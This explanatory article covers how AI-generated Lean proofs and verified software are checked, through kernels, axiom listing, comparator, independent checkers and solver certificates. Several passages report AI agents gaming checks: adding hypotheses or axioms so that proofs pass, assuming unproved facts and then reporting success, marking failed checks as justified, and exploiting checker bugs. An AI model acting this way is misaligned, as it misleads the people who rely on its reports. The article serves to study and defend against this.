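# Human review and automated checking of AI-generated formal proofs and audit artefacts

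## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a computer program has checked each step against a fixed set of logical rules. These programs are called proof assistants, and Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification, the formal statement of what the software must do. The practice is decades older than generative AI, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, and for most of that time people slowly wrote the proofs themselves.

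Language models now write formal proofs, sometimes so long that no one will read them. Anyone who receives such a proof has to work out how far to rely on the proof-checking software's report that it is correct.

### What the software checks

A formal statement is a sentence in the proof assistant's language whose meaning doesn't depend on context. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, start from the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. A mathematician can read this without pausing, but writing it in Lean requires deciding whether the natural numbers include 0 and whether the subtraction is in the natural numbers or the integers. Their software followed preset rules, which included 0 and put the subtraction in the integers. This particular claim is true under every choice.

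The words and symbols in a formal statement get their meaning from definitions, which are also Lean text that somebody wrote. Many are in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, and authors add others as needed. Changing a definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even though the theorem's text stays the same. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on. A user who has no proof yet can write the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, counts this among Lean's attractions because it lets people formalise results that depend on an open conjecture.

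A person or an AI writes a Lean proof mostly as a list of tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction". Lean turns them into one long expression, the proof term, and passes only that term to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof of the proposition as a program of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has its declared type.

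Software can check a proof that nobody understands because it checks each step by comparing expressions. Suppose one step uses the rule that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c. The kernel tests whether b is the same in both facts supplied to the rule and whether the conclusion is a ≤ c, unfolding definitions if necessary. The test is the same whether a, b and c are temperatures or ranks of groups, and it does not use the idea behind the step. A longer proof requires more comparisons of the same kind.

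The kernel can be small enough for people to audit. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from within Lean's development team, puts it at a few thousand lines. The AI that found the proof is not part of the kernel, and nobody has to trust the AI, because an error in its search can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

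Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim, the artefact and the verdict, which people tend to conflate when they talk of "verified results". The claim is what the author asserts in ordinary language. The artefact is the formal object that the tool checks, which in Lean is a statement with its definitions and proof. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact, for instance that it accepts the proof.

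Tools can settle whether a checker's verdict is right about the formal artefact. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a successful check establishes the encoded proposition relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. This is more careful than the claim in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on Lean in system identification (the fitting of mathematical models to measured data), that once the statement is right, the proof's correctness depends only on the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a bug that let the firm's researchers display a bogus "checked" proof of the theorem in Lean 4.33.1. Such bugs are ordinary engineering faults that developers can patch, as they did here, and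 an independently written checker provides a second check.

Nothing comparable exists for checking that an artefact matches its claim. A formal statement is faithful to a claim when it has the same objects, hypotheses, quantifiers and conclusion. The kernel never receives the claim, so it cannot compare the two, and adding a second kernel would not help. Eigner and colleagues report that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen proved in 2026 that faithfulness is undecidable in general, so no tool can fully automate the check.

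*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports an experiment with a research swarm, a large group of AI agents working on the same set of problems. Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof of what the task had asked for. This was a single project, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. But such a shortcut can occur without any malfunction, because the formal statement can follow from the definitions in the file even when those definitions are wrong for the task.

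The same separation applies to audit artefacts, the documents and files that people offer as evidence of assurance, such as lists of assumptions, findings reports and logs of checks. For example, the coverage map that Eigner and colleagues use records which artefact checks each claim and how, but such a map can be complete and still concern the wrong claims.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. In practice, any change to the bytes changes the digest. Before a statistical run, Eigner and colleagues compare digests to confirm that two programs hold the same data. An attestation is a signed statement by a person or system about the object with a given digest, for example that a named reviewer approved it. Digests and attestations help establish which file a judgement was about, but not whether the judgement was sound.

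### More than anyone can read

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten mathematical results by an internal model. Each came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck (*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze company blog, 2026). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the top-line results in this second release had Lean formalisations, according to OpenAI's repository as cited by Eigner and colleagues. The company also warned there that some of the unformalised results could have issues.

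On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, which left 719, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the revisions dealt with faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel is very good at catching sign errors, because a later step then fails to follow. But a faulty hypothesis in the manuscript can go undetected. If the Lean version contains a condition that the manuscript leaves out, Lean accepts the proof even though the theorem in the manuscript is wrong.

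Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to turn out to be correct or fixable and worries mainly about the majority that have not been formalised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That seems the right main worry, but there are also problems with the formalised results. Experts complain that the Lean code takes a long time to assess and sometimes does not match the papers, according to the French article *« De la pure folie »*. The 42% is therefore best understood as the share of results whose individual steps a machine can check, and somebody still has to compare the Lean statements with the papers.

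The length of individual proofs is also a problem. Trail of Bits puts Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* has about 14 million, which Anthropic's model Claude produced in eleven days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to get through 13 million lines, and would not understand them at that speed. Verified software is moving in the same direction. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

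Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that a person should check a proof's statement, definitions and assumptions, and leave the rest to the proof assistant's kernel. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has an enormous proof but a short statement: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually simple case because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) concerns a theorem from quantum complexity theory, with a Lean proof written entirely by language models. The human auditors had to read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives, to look for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses.

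### A ledger that creates money

An unintended hypothesis is easiest to recognise in something small. Take a ledger that gives each of a fixed set of accounts a balance, which is a natural number. A function called `transfer` debits the sender and then credits the receiver, taking the receiver's balance from the ledger as it stands after the debit. (The order matters when somebody transfers money to their own account.) The claim is that a transfer never changes the total amount of money. Someone asks an AI to write this down in Lean and prove it, and the first attempt looks like this:

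```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev Ledger (Account : Type) := Account → Nat

variable {Account : Type} [Fintype Account] [DecidableEq Account]

def total (l : Ledger Account) : Nat := ∑ a, l a

def transfer (l : Ledger Account) (sender receiver : Account)
    (amount : Nat) : Ledger Account :=
  let debited : Ledger Account :=
    Function.update l sender (l sender - amount)
  Function.update debited receiver (debited receiver + amount)

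theorem transfer_total (l : Ledger Account)
    (sender receiver : Account) (amount : Nat) :
    total (transfer l sender receiver amount) = total l
```

The `variable` line makes the number of accounts finite and lets Lean check whether two accounts are the same. `Function.update` changes one balance and leaves the others alone. The last three lines are the formal statement, which matches the claim that for every ledger, sender, receiver and amount, the total after the transfer equals the total before.

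The AI cannot prove it, because it is false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. This convention was harmless with n³ − n, since n³ is never smaller than n. In the ledger, however, a transfer that exceeds the sender's balance adds the excess to the total. If the sender has 3 and the receiver has 10, a transfer of 5 leaves them with 0 and 15, which raises the total from 13 to 15.

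So the AI adds a hypothesis, `Covered`, which requires the amount to be at most the sender's balance:

```lean
def Covered (l : Ledger Account) (sender : Account)
    (amount : Nat) : Prop := amount ≤ l sender

theorem transfer_total (l : Ledger Account)
    (sender receiver : Account) (amount : Nat)
    (h : Covered l sender amount) :
    total (transfer l sender receiver amount) = total l
```

Now the debit removes the same amount that the credit adds, and the proof passes. The function `transfer` has not changed. Given balances of 3 and 10 and an amount of 5, it still returns 0 and 15, but the theorem no longer covers that case.

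Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and prove that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* summarises the theorem as saying that this always happens, but the Lean statement also requires the data to be smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes. The essay notes this condition and calls it an artefact of the proof, because the AI, with little guidance, picked a limit that was enough to make the proof work. A one-gigabyte limit may not matter for most uses, but it might for somebody who compresses disk images, who would have to read the theorem's hypotheses to find out.

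Such additions are likely when an AI is judged only by whether Lean accepts its text, because adding a hypothesis is often the quickest way to get it accepted. The hypothesis is reasonable if the bank's other software refuses any payment that exceeds the balance. `Covered` then records a fact about how `transfer` is used, and a competent engineer might have written the same line. But if the claim was about every transfer the function can perform, the theorem is narrower than the claim and leaves out the case in which a transfer creates money.

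A reader who has the file and a report that Lean accepted `transfer_total` still does not know what the ledger's owner meant by "a transfer", or whether some program elsewhere calls the function without first checking the balance. It is also unclear whether the owner wanted only a constant total, since a `transfer` that moved nothing would also satisfy the theorem. Until the reader runs Lean, the only evidence that it accepted the proof is the AI's report.

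## Checking a Lean proof by machine

Anyone who has the files can run Lean on them, so nobody needs to take the AI's word that a proof passed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's formalisation himself when it was released. How much a successful run establishes depends on the kind of check, and Lean's reference manual describes four, in increasing order of strength. The weakest takes no effort and catches honest mistakes, and the strongest guards against an author who may be trying to cheat.

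### Check marks and clean builds

In an editor, the ledger file shows two blue check marks beside `transfer_total` once Lean has accepted its proof. Running Lean's build tool on the file's module with `lake build` gives the same assurance if it finishes without errors or warnings. Either result means that Lean could interpret the statement, using the notation and definitions in the file and its imports, and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. This rules out an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the proof itself, and ordinary bugs in tactics, since the kernel checks what tactics produce.

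The check marks apply only to the theorem beside them. Suppose the AI states a lemma that the debit lowers the total by exactly the amount debited, writes `sorry` in place of its proof, and then derives `transfer_total` from the lemma. Lean prints a warning at the lemma, but `transfer_total` still gets its two marks. If the lemma is in an imported file, someone reading only the main file will not see the warning.

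A reader who stops here trusts that whoever wrote each imported file was honest, ran the same check on their own work and used no unsound axioms. The reader also trusts the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits displayed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had blue check marks because of a fault in a function that extracts substrings, which is outside the kernel. The firm's researchers found the fault while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

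### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms` exposes the hidden `sorry`. Lean treats each `sorry` as an appeal to a special axiom, `sorryAx`, and the command lists every axiom that a theorem uses, whether directly or through other theorems. For a complete proof of `transfer_total`, the output would normally look like this:

```lean
#print axioms transfer_total
-- 'transfer_total' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
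```

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and Lean uses it to help derive the usual rules of classical logic, such as proof by contradiction. `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician declare related things equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. A theorem may use all, some or none of these axioms.

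Any other name in the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on is incomplete. A name that the author invented means that the author declared a new axiom. Instead of adding the `Covered` hypothesis, for example, the AI could have written this:

```lean
axiom always_covered {Account : Type} (l : Ledger Account)
    (sender : Account) (amount : Nat) : amount ≤ l sender
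```

The AI can use this axiom to prove the original theorem, which has no hypothesis about the balance. But the axiom is false, since it implies that 5 is at most 3 when somebody tries to send 5 from a balance of 3. Lean can prove anything from a false axiom, including 0 = 1. `#print axioms` would list `always_covered`, so a reader would know to ask about it.

However, the command would not list `Covered`, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement. An author can therefore keep an assumption off the list of axioms by making it a hypothesis, and only someone who reads the statement will find it.

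The command also does not work in files that use Lean's module system. The manual's remedy is to import the module into an ordinary file and run the command there.

### Native evaluation

The remaining name a reader may see is `Lean.trustCompiler`. Lean can prove some facts by calculation. To prove that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, the tactic `decide` finds a procedure that settles the question, and the kernel runs it. The kernel is slow at large calculations, so the variant `decide +native` compiles the procedure into machine code, runs it and records the answer with an axiom. With this method, called native evaluation, the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the calculation.

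The compiled code may not agree with the definition. A library's author can give the compiler a faster replacement for a Lean function without proving that the two give the same results. If a fast primality test wrongly returned "prime" for 91, native evaluation would produce a proof that 91 is prime, even though evaluating the definition in the kernel would show that it is 7 × 13.

According to the manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about binary numbers of fixed length. The reader then has to trust Lean's compiler and standard library as well as the kernel, much as users of solver-backed program verifiers have to trust the solvers. Native evaluation is riskier when the author of a proof invokes it directly, because the same author may have supplied the faulty replacement. The stronger checks below have no access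 to the compiler, so a proof that has to pass them cannot use native evaluation.

### Replaying the stored proof

Tactics are programs, and a Lean file can define new ones. They run in the same process that keeps the list of accepted theorems, and they can use low-level functions to add a theorem to that list without the kernel checking it. The check marks and the list of axioms do not reliably reveal this.

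Lean stores each file's declarations and proofs in a compiled `.olean` file. The command `lean4checker --fresh` reads these files and runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, so it rejects an invalid theorem that somebody added without a kernel check. The replay also catches bugs in Lean's own bookkeeping, for instance when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. Without `--fresh`, the tool can save time by skipping libraries that the reader already trusts. The manual recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes.

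The lean4checker tool doesn't validate the format of `.olean` files, and an attacker can craft malformed ones. Building the proof is also dangerous because it runs the author's code on the reader's computer. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one Lean proof, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the proof's own files can spoil the verification or destroy files. Once such code has taken over the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted.

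### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the attempt contains many mistakes. It calls code malicious if it is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

The manual gives no reason for this, and the classification looks harsh, since most AI-written proofs presumably contain no tricks. A likely reason is how developers train these systems. If the reward depends on Lean accepting the text, exploiting a bug in Lean earns as much reward as a proof. In October 2025, Jason Rute raised the worry that long proofs from AI trained by reinforcement learning might contain subtle hacks (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). A mathematician who stumbled on a bug in Lean would probably notice that something was wrong, but a system searching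 for text that Lean accepts may use the bug without intending to deceive anyone. Nobody can rule this out without reading the proof.

A clean build, a clean list of axioms and a pass from lean4checker are therefore not enough for an AI proof that nobody has read, because each assumes at least some honesty on the author's part. The manual is not quite consistent here, since it reserves its strongest check, a tool called comparator, for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards, which would leave out most AI proofs. In its release notes of 22 July, Lean (2026) more broadly recommends comparator as the way to check possibly dishonest proofs. This is the better rule for any AI proof that someone intends to rely on, because comparator requires only computing time and a trusted statement of the theorem, and that person needs the statement anyway.

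### Comparator

The ledger's owner first writes a challenge file on a computer that has never stored or run the AI's code. The file defines `Ledger`, `total` and `transfer`. It also states the theorem the owner wants proved, which is `transfer_total` as the AI first stated it, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

A short configuration file names the challenge, the AI's solution, the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use. The sample configuration in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

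Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting proof to a data file. It does not use the AI's code after this step. Outside the sandbox, comparator validates the file's format, replays the proof through Lean's kernel and checks that it proves the theorem in the challenge file.

The AI's `transfer_total` fails this last comparison because it has a hypothesis, `h : Covered l sender amount`, that the challenge lacks. The owner finds out about the missing case without reading any of the AI's work. However, if the owner had also asked the AI to write the statement and pasted that version into the challenge file, the proof would have passed.

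Exporting the proof also makes it easier to use other checkers. In a January thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Joachim Breitner said the export format encodes text safely, so a checker only has to decide whether a text file contains a good proof. The manual's chapter describes comparator as using only the official kernel, but Lean's documentation page *Comparator* now lists nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, as an optional second kernel.

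Anyone who relies on comparator still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the sandbox and comparator's own code work, and that the challenge file contains the right statement. In December 2025, when the tool was still new, Rute called for it to be "battle-tested" before anyone needed it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Seven months later, the assumption that the kernel implements Lean's logic correctly proved false.

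### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda accepted it.

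Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described what followed in a postmortem, and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces its main dates. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, which no sound system can prove and from which everything follows, and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the team merged it. The repaired version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

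The kernel skipped part of its type checking when it handled one complicated kind of data-type definition. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry on the bug in a vulnerability database, the proof of `False` used no axioms, so `#print axioms` would have shown nothing suspicious. Lean4checker would not have helped either, because it replays proofs through the same kernel. Lean's notice accompanying the fix (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even when the user ran comparator.

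Nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar's proof got past it by exploiting an unrelated one, which someone else had separately reported and nanoda's developers had just fixed. The newest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, but a reader with a slightly older copy would have seen two independent checkers accept a false result.

Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a search for a false proof that passes them all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the common argument for using several, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is true, and an honest proof that happens to run into a flaw in one checker will rarely run into a different flaw in a second. But a false proof can pass two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. Someone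 looking for such a proof, or an AI system that tries thousands of variants, can aim at both, so the chances of failure do not simply multiply as they would for independent accidents.

A second checker was still worth having that summer. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was already safe from it. Lean's August release notes list further kernel fixes, including some for bugs that survive the export and affect comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. The sensible practice is to run more than one checker and keep them all up to date.

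Kumar's disproof also drew attention because it claimed to refute a famous conjecture, and people tend to look for flaws in a machine-checked result of that kind. If somebody had used the same trick to prove a routine lemma about bank balances, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The number of checkers has grown quickly. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a Lean site that runs checkers against a common set of tests, listed 36, written in languages including Haskell, Fortran and COBOL. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the set. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one, so adding another checker adds little assurance unless it is reliable.

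One way to choose a checker is to look for one with a proof of its own correctness. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented a checker written in Lean and proved parts of it correct. Two later checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Such proofs give a different kind of assurance from a good test score, but that assurance depends on whoever checked the proofs and on the compiler that built the checkers. In the arena, both checkers declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Declining is a good way for a checker of last resort to fail. Rute asked for much the same in May 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), writing that a secure tool might turn away some valid proofs but must never accept an invalid one.

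### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known family of trivial ones, have real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, along with a four-page note. He has acknowledged that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in it.

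A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had full confidence in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the text, which goes through four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean and mathematics. The post was published on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release.

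The first criterion is that the formal statement is correct. The communities used Mathlib's definition `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. The joint statement doesn't name these experts, but the history of the definition is public. Loeffler and Stoll described the definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a journal article published 16 months before the proof appeared. They had no proof to accommodate, so they had no reason to choose a convenient wording.

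The second criterion is that the library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all obtained the same exported proof file.

The communities then had to establish that the library proves Mathlib's statement and not just a similar one. They wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, a larger version of the challenge file described in the previous sections. Comparator and con-leche's comparison function both showed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches this statement exactly.

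The last criterion is that the proof is valid. For this check, the joint statement lists the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in other programming languages. All of them checked the exported file, so malicious code in the Lean sources could not affect them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. He found that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, initially failed on five of the files because it reached a limit on computation steps, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. He also compared five target theorems with their intended statements. These theorems include a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis that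 covers Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

Two of Sutherland's runs were unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. One was a check of the complete export with Lean's official kernel, and the other was an end-to-end check. The joint statement of 21 November already lists the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export, so presumably somebody else had completed that check. The delay gives little cause for concern because several other checkers agreed. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

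The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathematicians usually come to accept a proof by reading it, and they have barely begun to read this one. But the case for the theorem's truth is already very strong. For the result to be wrong, either a statement that specialists had examined long beforehand must contain a defect, or a false proof must have passed every one of these checkers, including two with correctness proofs of their own.

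An earlier and much smaller announcement shows why the statement came first on the list. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) told the Lean community that he had formalised an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis and that it was "verified without sorry". Within minutes, Michael Rothgang pointed to a line in the code whose comment described it as a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function. Lean had accepted a theorem about the stand-in.

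### The statement in the challenge file

Software can do almost all of this checking without supervision. The build succeeds or fails, the axioms are on the permitted list or not, and each checker accepts or rejects the exported file. People have to decide which axioms to permit and which checkers to run, but they can do this once for many proofs. If a proof uses an axiom that isn't on the list, comparator can reject the proof automatically, and nobody needs to judge the axiom unless the author asks for an exception.

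The exception is the challenge statement and the definitions it relies on. Comparator takes the statement as given, so every later result applies to the statement as written. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had already written the statement and its definitions in a library before there was a proof to check. The ledger's owner has no such library, because nobody has published an agreed definition of a transfer. The owner therefore has to write the statement or read the AI's version closely enough to take responsibility for it.

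## Checking verified software and the assumptions around it

The ledger in the examples above is a Lean program, but most deployed software uses languages such as C, Rust or Ada. Program verifiers can check some of this software against a specification. Verus does this for Rust, and GNATprove does it for SPARK, a subset of Ada for high-integrity software. The programmer gives each function a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. The verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition produces a result meeting the postcondition.

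### Solver queries

A verifier checks a function by looking for a counterexample. For example, in a transfer of amount a between two different accounts, the sender starts with s and the receiver with r. If subtraction stops at 0, as it does in Lean, the new balances are max(s − a, 0) and r + a. The verifier passes these formulas to a separate program, called a solver, which searches for natural numbers s, r and a that make the new total differ from the old one.

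The solver can return s = 3, r = 10 and a = 5. These values satisfy the query, so the verifier rejects the function. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by adding up the balances. If the programmer adds the precondition a ≤ s, no such values exist, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the verifier accepts the function.

Verus accepts a function when a solver called z3 reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists. Lean's kernel receives a complete proof and checks each step, but z3's answer normally comes with no proof to inspect. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs, which can make it report "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists. Verus also translates a Rust program through several intermediate languages to produce the query for z3, and a mistake in translation can produce a query about a slightly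 different program.

The solver and the translation therefore both belong to the trusted base, which is everything that verification does not check but that must be correct for its verdict to be right. GNATprove has the same dependence because it uses the Why3 platform to produce its queries and solvers such as CVC5 and z3 to answer them.

Some of this trust has theoretical support. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry et al., 2026) gives the first semantic soundness proof for a significant subset of Verus. Such a proof supports the rules Verus follows, but the program that applies them can still contain bugs. Philipp knows of three in the version he used, and each lets Verus accept a false statement in an ordinary program.

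### A certificate for "unsatisfiable"

A solver can also write down why no solution exists, in a file called a certificate. Philipp illustrates this with four clauses about two statements, x and y, each of which is either true or false:

```text
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

No choice of x and y satisfies all four. A certificate can show this in two steps, each listing the clauses that justify it:

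```text
5.  x                 from 1, 2
6.  contradiction     from 5, 3, 4
```

In step 5, if x is false, clause 1 requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. In step 6, x is true by step 5, so clause 3 requires y to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

A reader could try all four true-or-false combinations of two statements, but 300 statements have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a solver may take hours to find a refutation. Checking the refutation is much easier because each step lists the clauses to use, in order, so the checker never has to search. A program that only follows such lists can be small enough for somebody to prove it correct. The checker then rejects any bad certificate from a faulty solver, so the solver cannot get a satisfiable formula accepted as unsatisfiable.

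Queries from real programs also contain integers, functions and data types, so their certificates need more kinds of steps. For example, a step may conclude that b has some property because a has it and a = b. z3 did not produce certificates in the form Philipp needed, so his AI agents extended it to do so. Where the extended z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, and the checker rejects any certificate that depends on a hole.

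### A verification farm

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, calls his system a verification farm. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all its specifications, proofs and code. A human decided what to build and checked whether the specifications expressed the intended meaning. No human reviewed the code or the proofs.

The farm's main products are certificate checkers. For each kind of certificate, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that an accepted certificate rules out any solution. Isabelle generated a slow reference checker from the specification. Other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Only certificates for binary and floating-point arithmetic have a single checker.

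An agent that cannot prove its code correct may try to change the specification instead, so Philipp freezes each specification after review. The human checks its meaning, and other agents look for counterexamples. The system then rejects any changes to the specification by the agents that implement it, but they can report evidence that it is unworkable. Freezing does not correct mistakes that the reviewers missed.

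Agents can also leave the specification unchanged and assume the difficult part of the proof. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists several ways to do this, including an `assume` statement and the `external_body` marker, which makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking the function's code. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that if a specification accepted this way is wrong, it can subvert Verus' guarantees. Philipp's earlier paper *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that told GNATprove to assume the facts it could not prove and then reported success. AdaCore describes an agent that got stuck on a SPARK proof and marked the failed checks as justified.

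A ban on such bypasses would not work, because verified programs have to call unverified code to read files or use a network. Instead, the farm keeps a trust manifest with each artefact, listing every assumption, bypass and unchecked tool the artefact relies on, with a reason for each. A program compares the bypasses in the code with those in the manifest, and the check fails if they differ. Philipp has not yet had an outside party sign the manifests.

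Before new work enters the farm, a separate agent rebuilds it from a clean state and repeats every check instead of relying on the original agent's reported results. This caught some errors, including a comparison written by the integrating agent that always succeeded because the file names were wrong and it compared no files.

Philipp tested the farm on 20 Rust packages, for which Verus produced 3,726 queries. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of the queries, and the separate arithmetic checker accepted the other 16. Another tool confirmed the last step of Verus's translation for every query. All the checking took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had taken.

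Three of the 20 packages are the fast checkers. Their own proofs rely on z3, but the result is not circular because the reference checkers, which do not use Verus, also accepted the certificates. The other 17 are small examples from Philipp's earlier tutorial and from an agent's survey of Verus features. The full score is therefore good evidence that certificates can replace trust in z3 for this code, but weak evidence about how many queries from other people's software would pass. Most of the translation from Rust must still be trusted.

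The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications for human review come to only about 5,100 lines. But the trusted base also contains more than 8,000 lines of parsers, drivers and output code that no human read. A reviewing agent deliberately introduced 18 errors into one parser, and the original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led to a wrong verdict. New tests catch all 18 errors.

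### Defects in solvers and checkers

Comparing the farm's checkers with existing tools revealed soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. In its default configuration, z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for a solvable problem about finite sets. The solver clasp reported an answer as optimal when a better one existed. None of the solver defects affected the queries in Philipp's test.

The faults in proof checkers are more worrying for anyone who treats a second tool as a safeguard. One checker accepted a final contradiction that no clauses supported. Another, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8 and found a contradiction in a satisfiable formula. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026, and within three days the developers of clasp and z3 had fixed several.

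The solver Sundance produced a subtler error. It ignored commands that remove an assumption from a problem, so it could include a condition that no longer applied. It then gave a valid refutation of this altered problem, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. A certificate is only useful if the checker independently determines which problem the certificate should refute. Philipp's checkers for Verus queries do this by reading the original query with their own parser.

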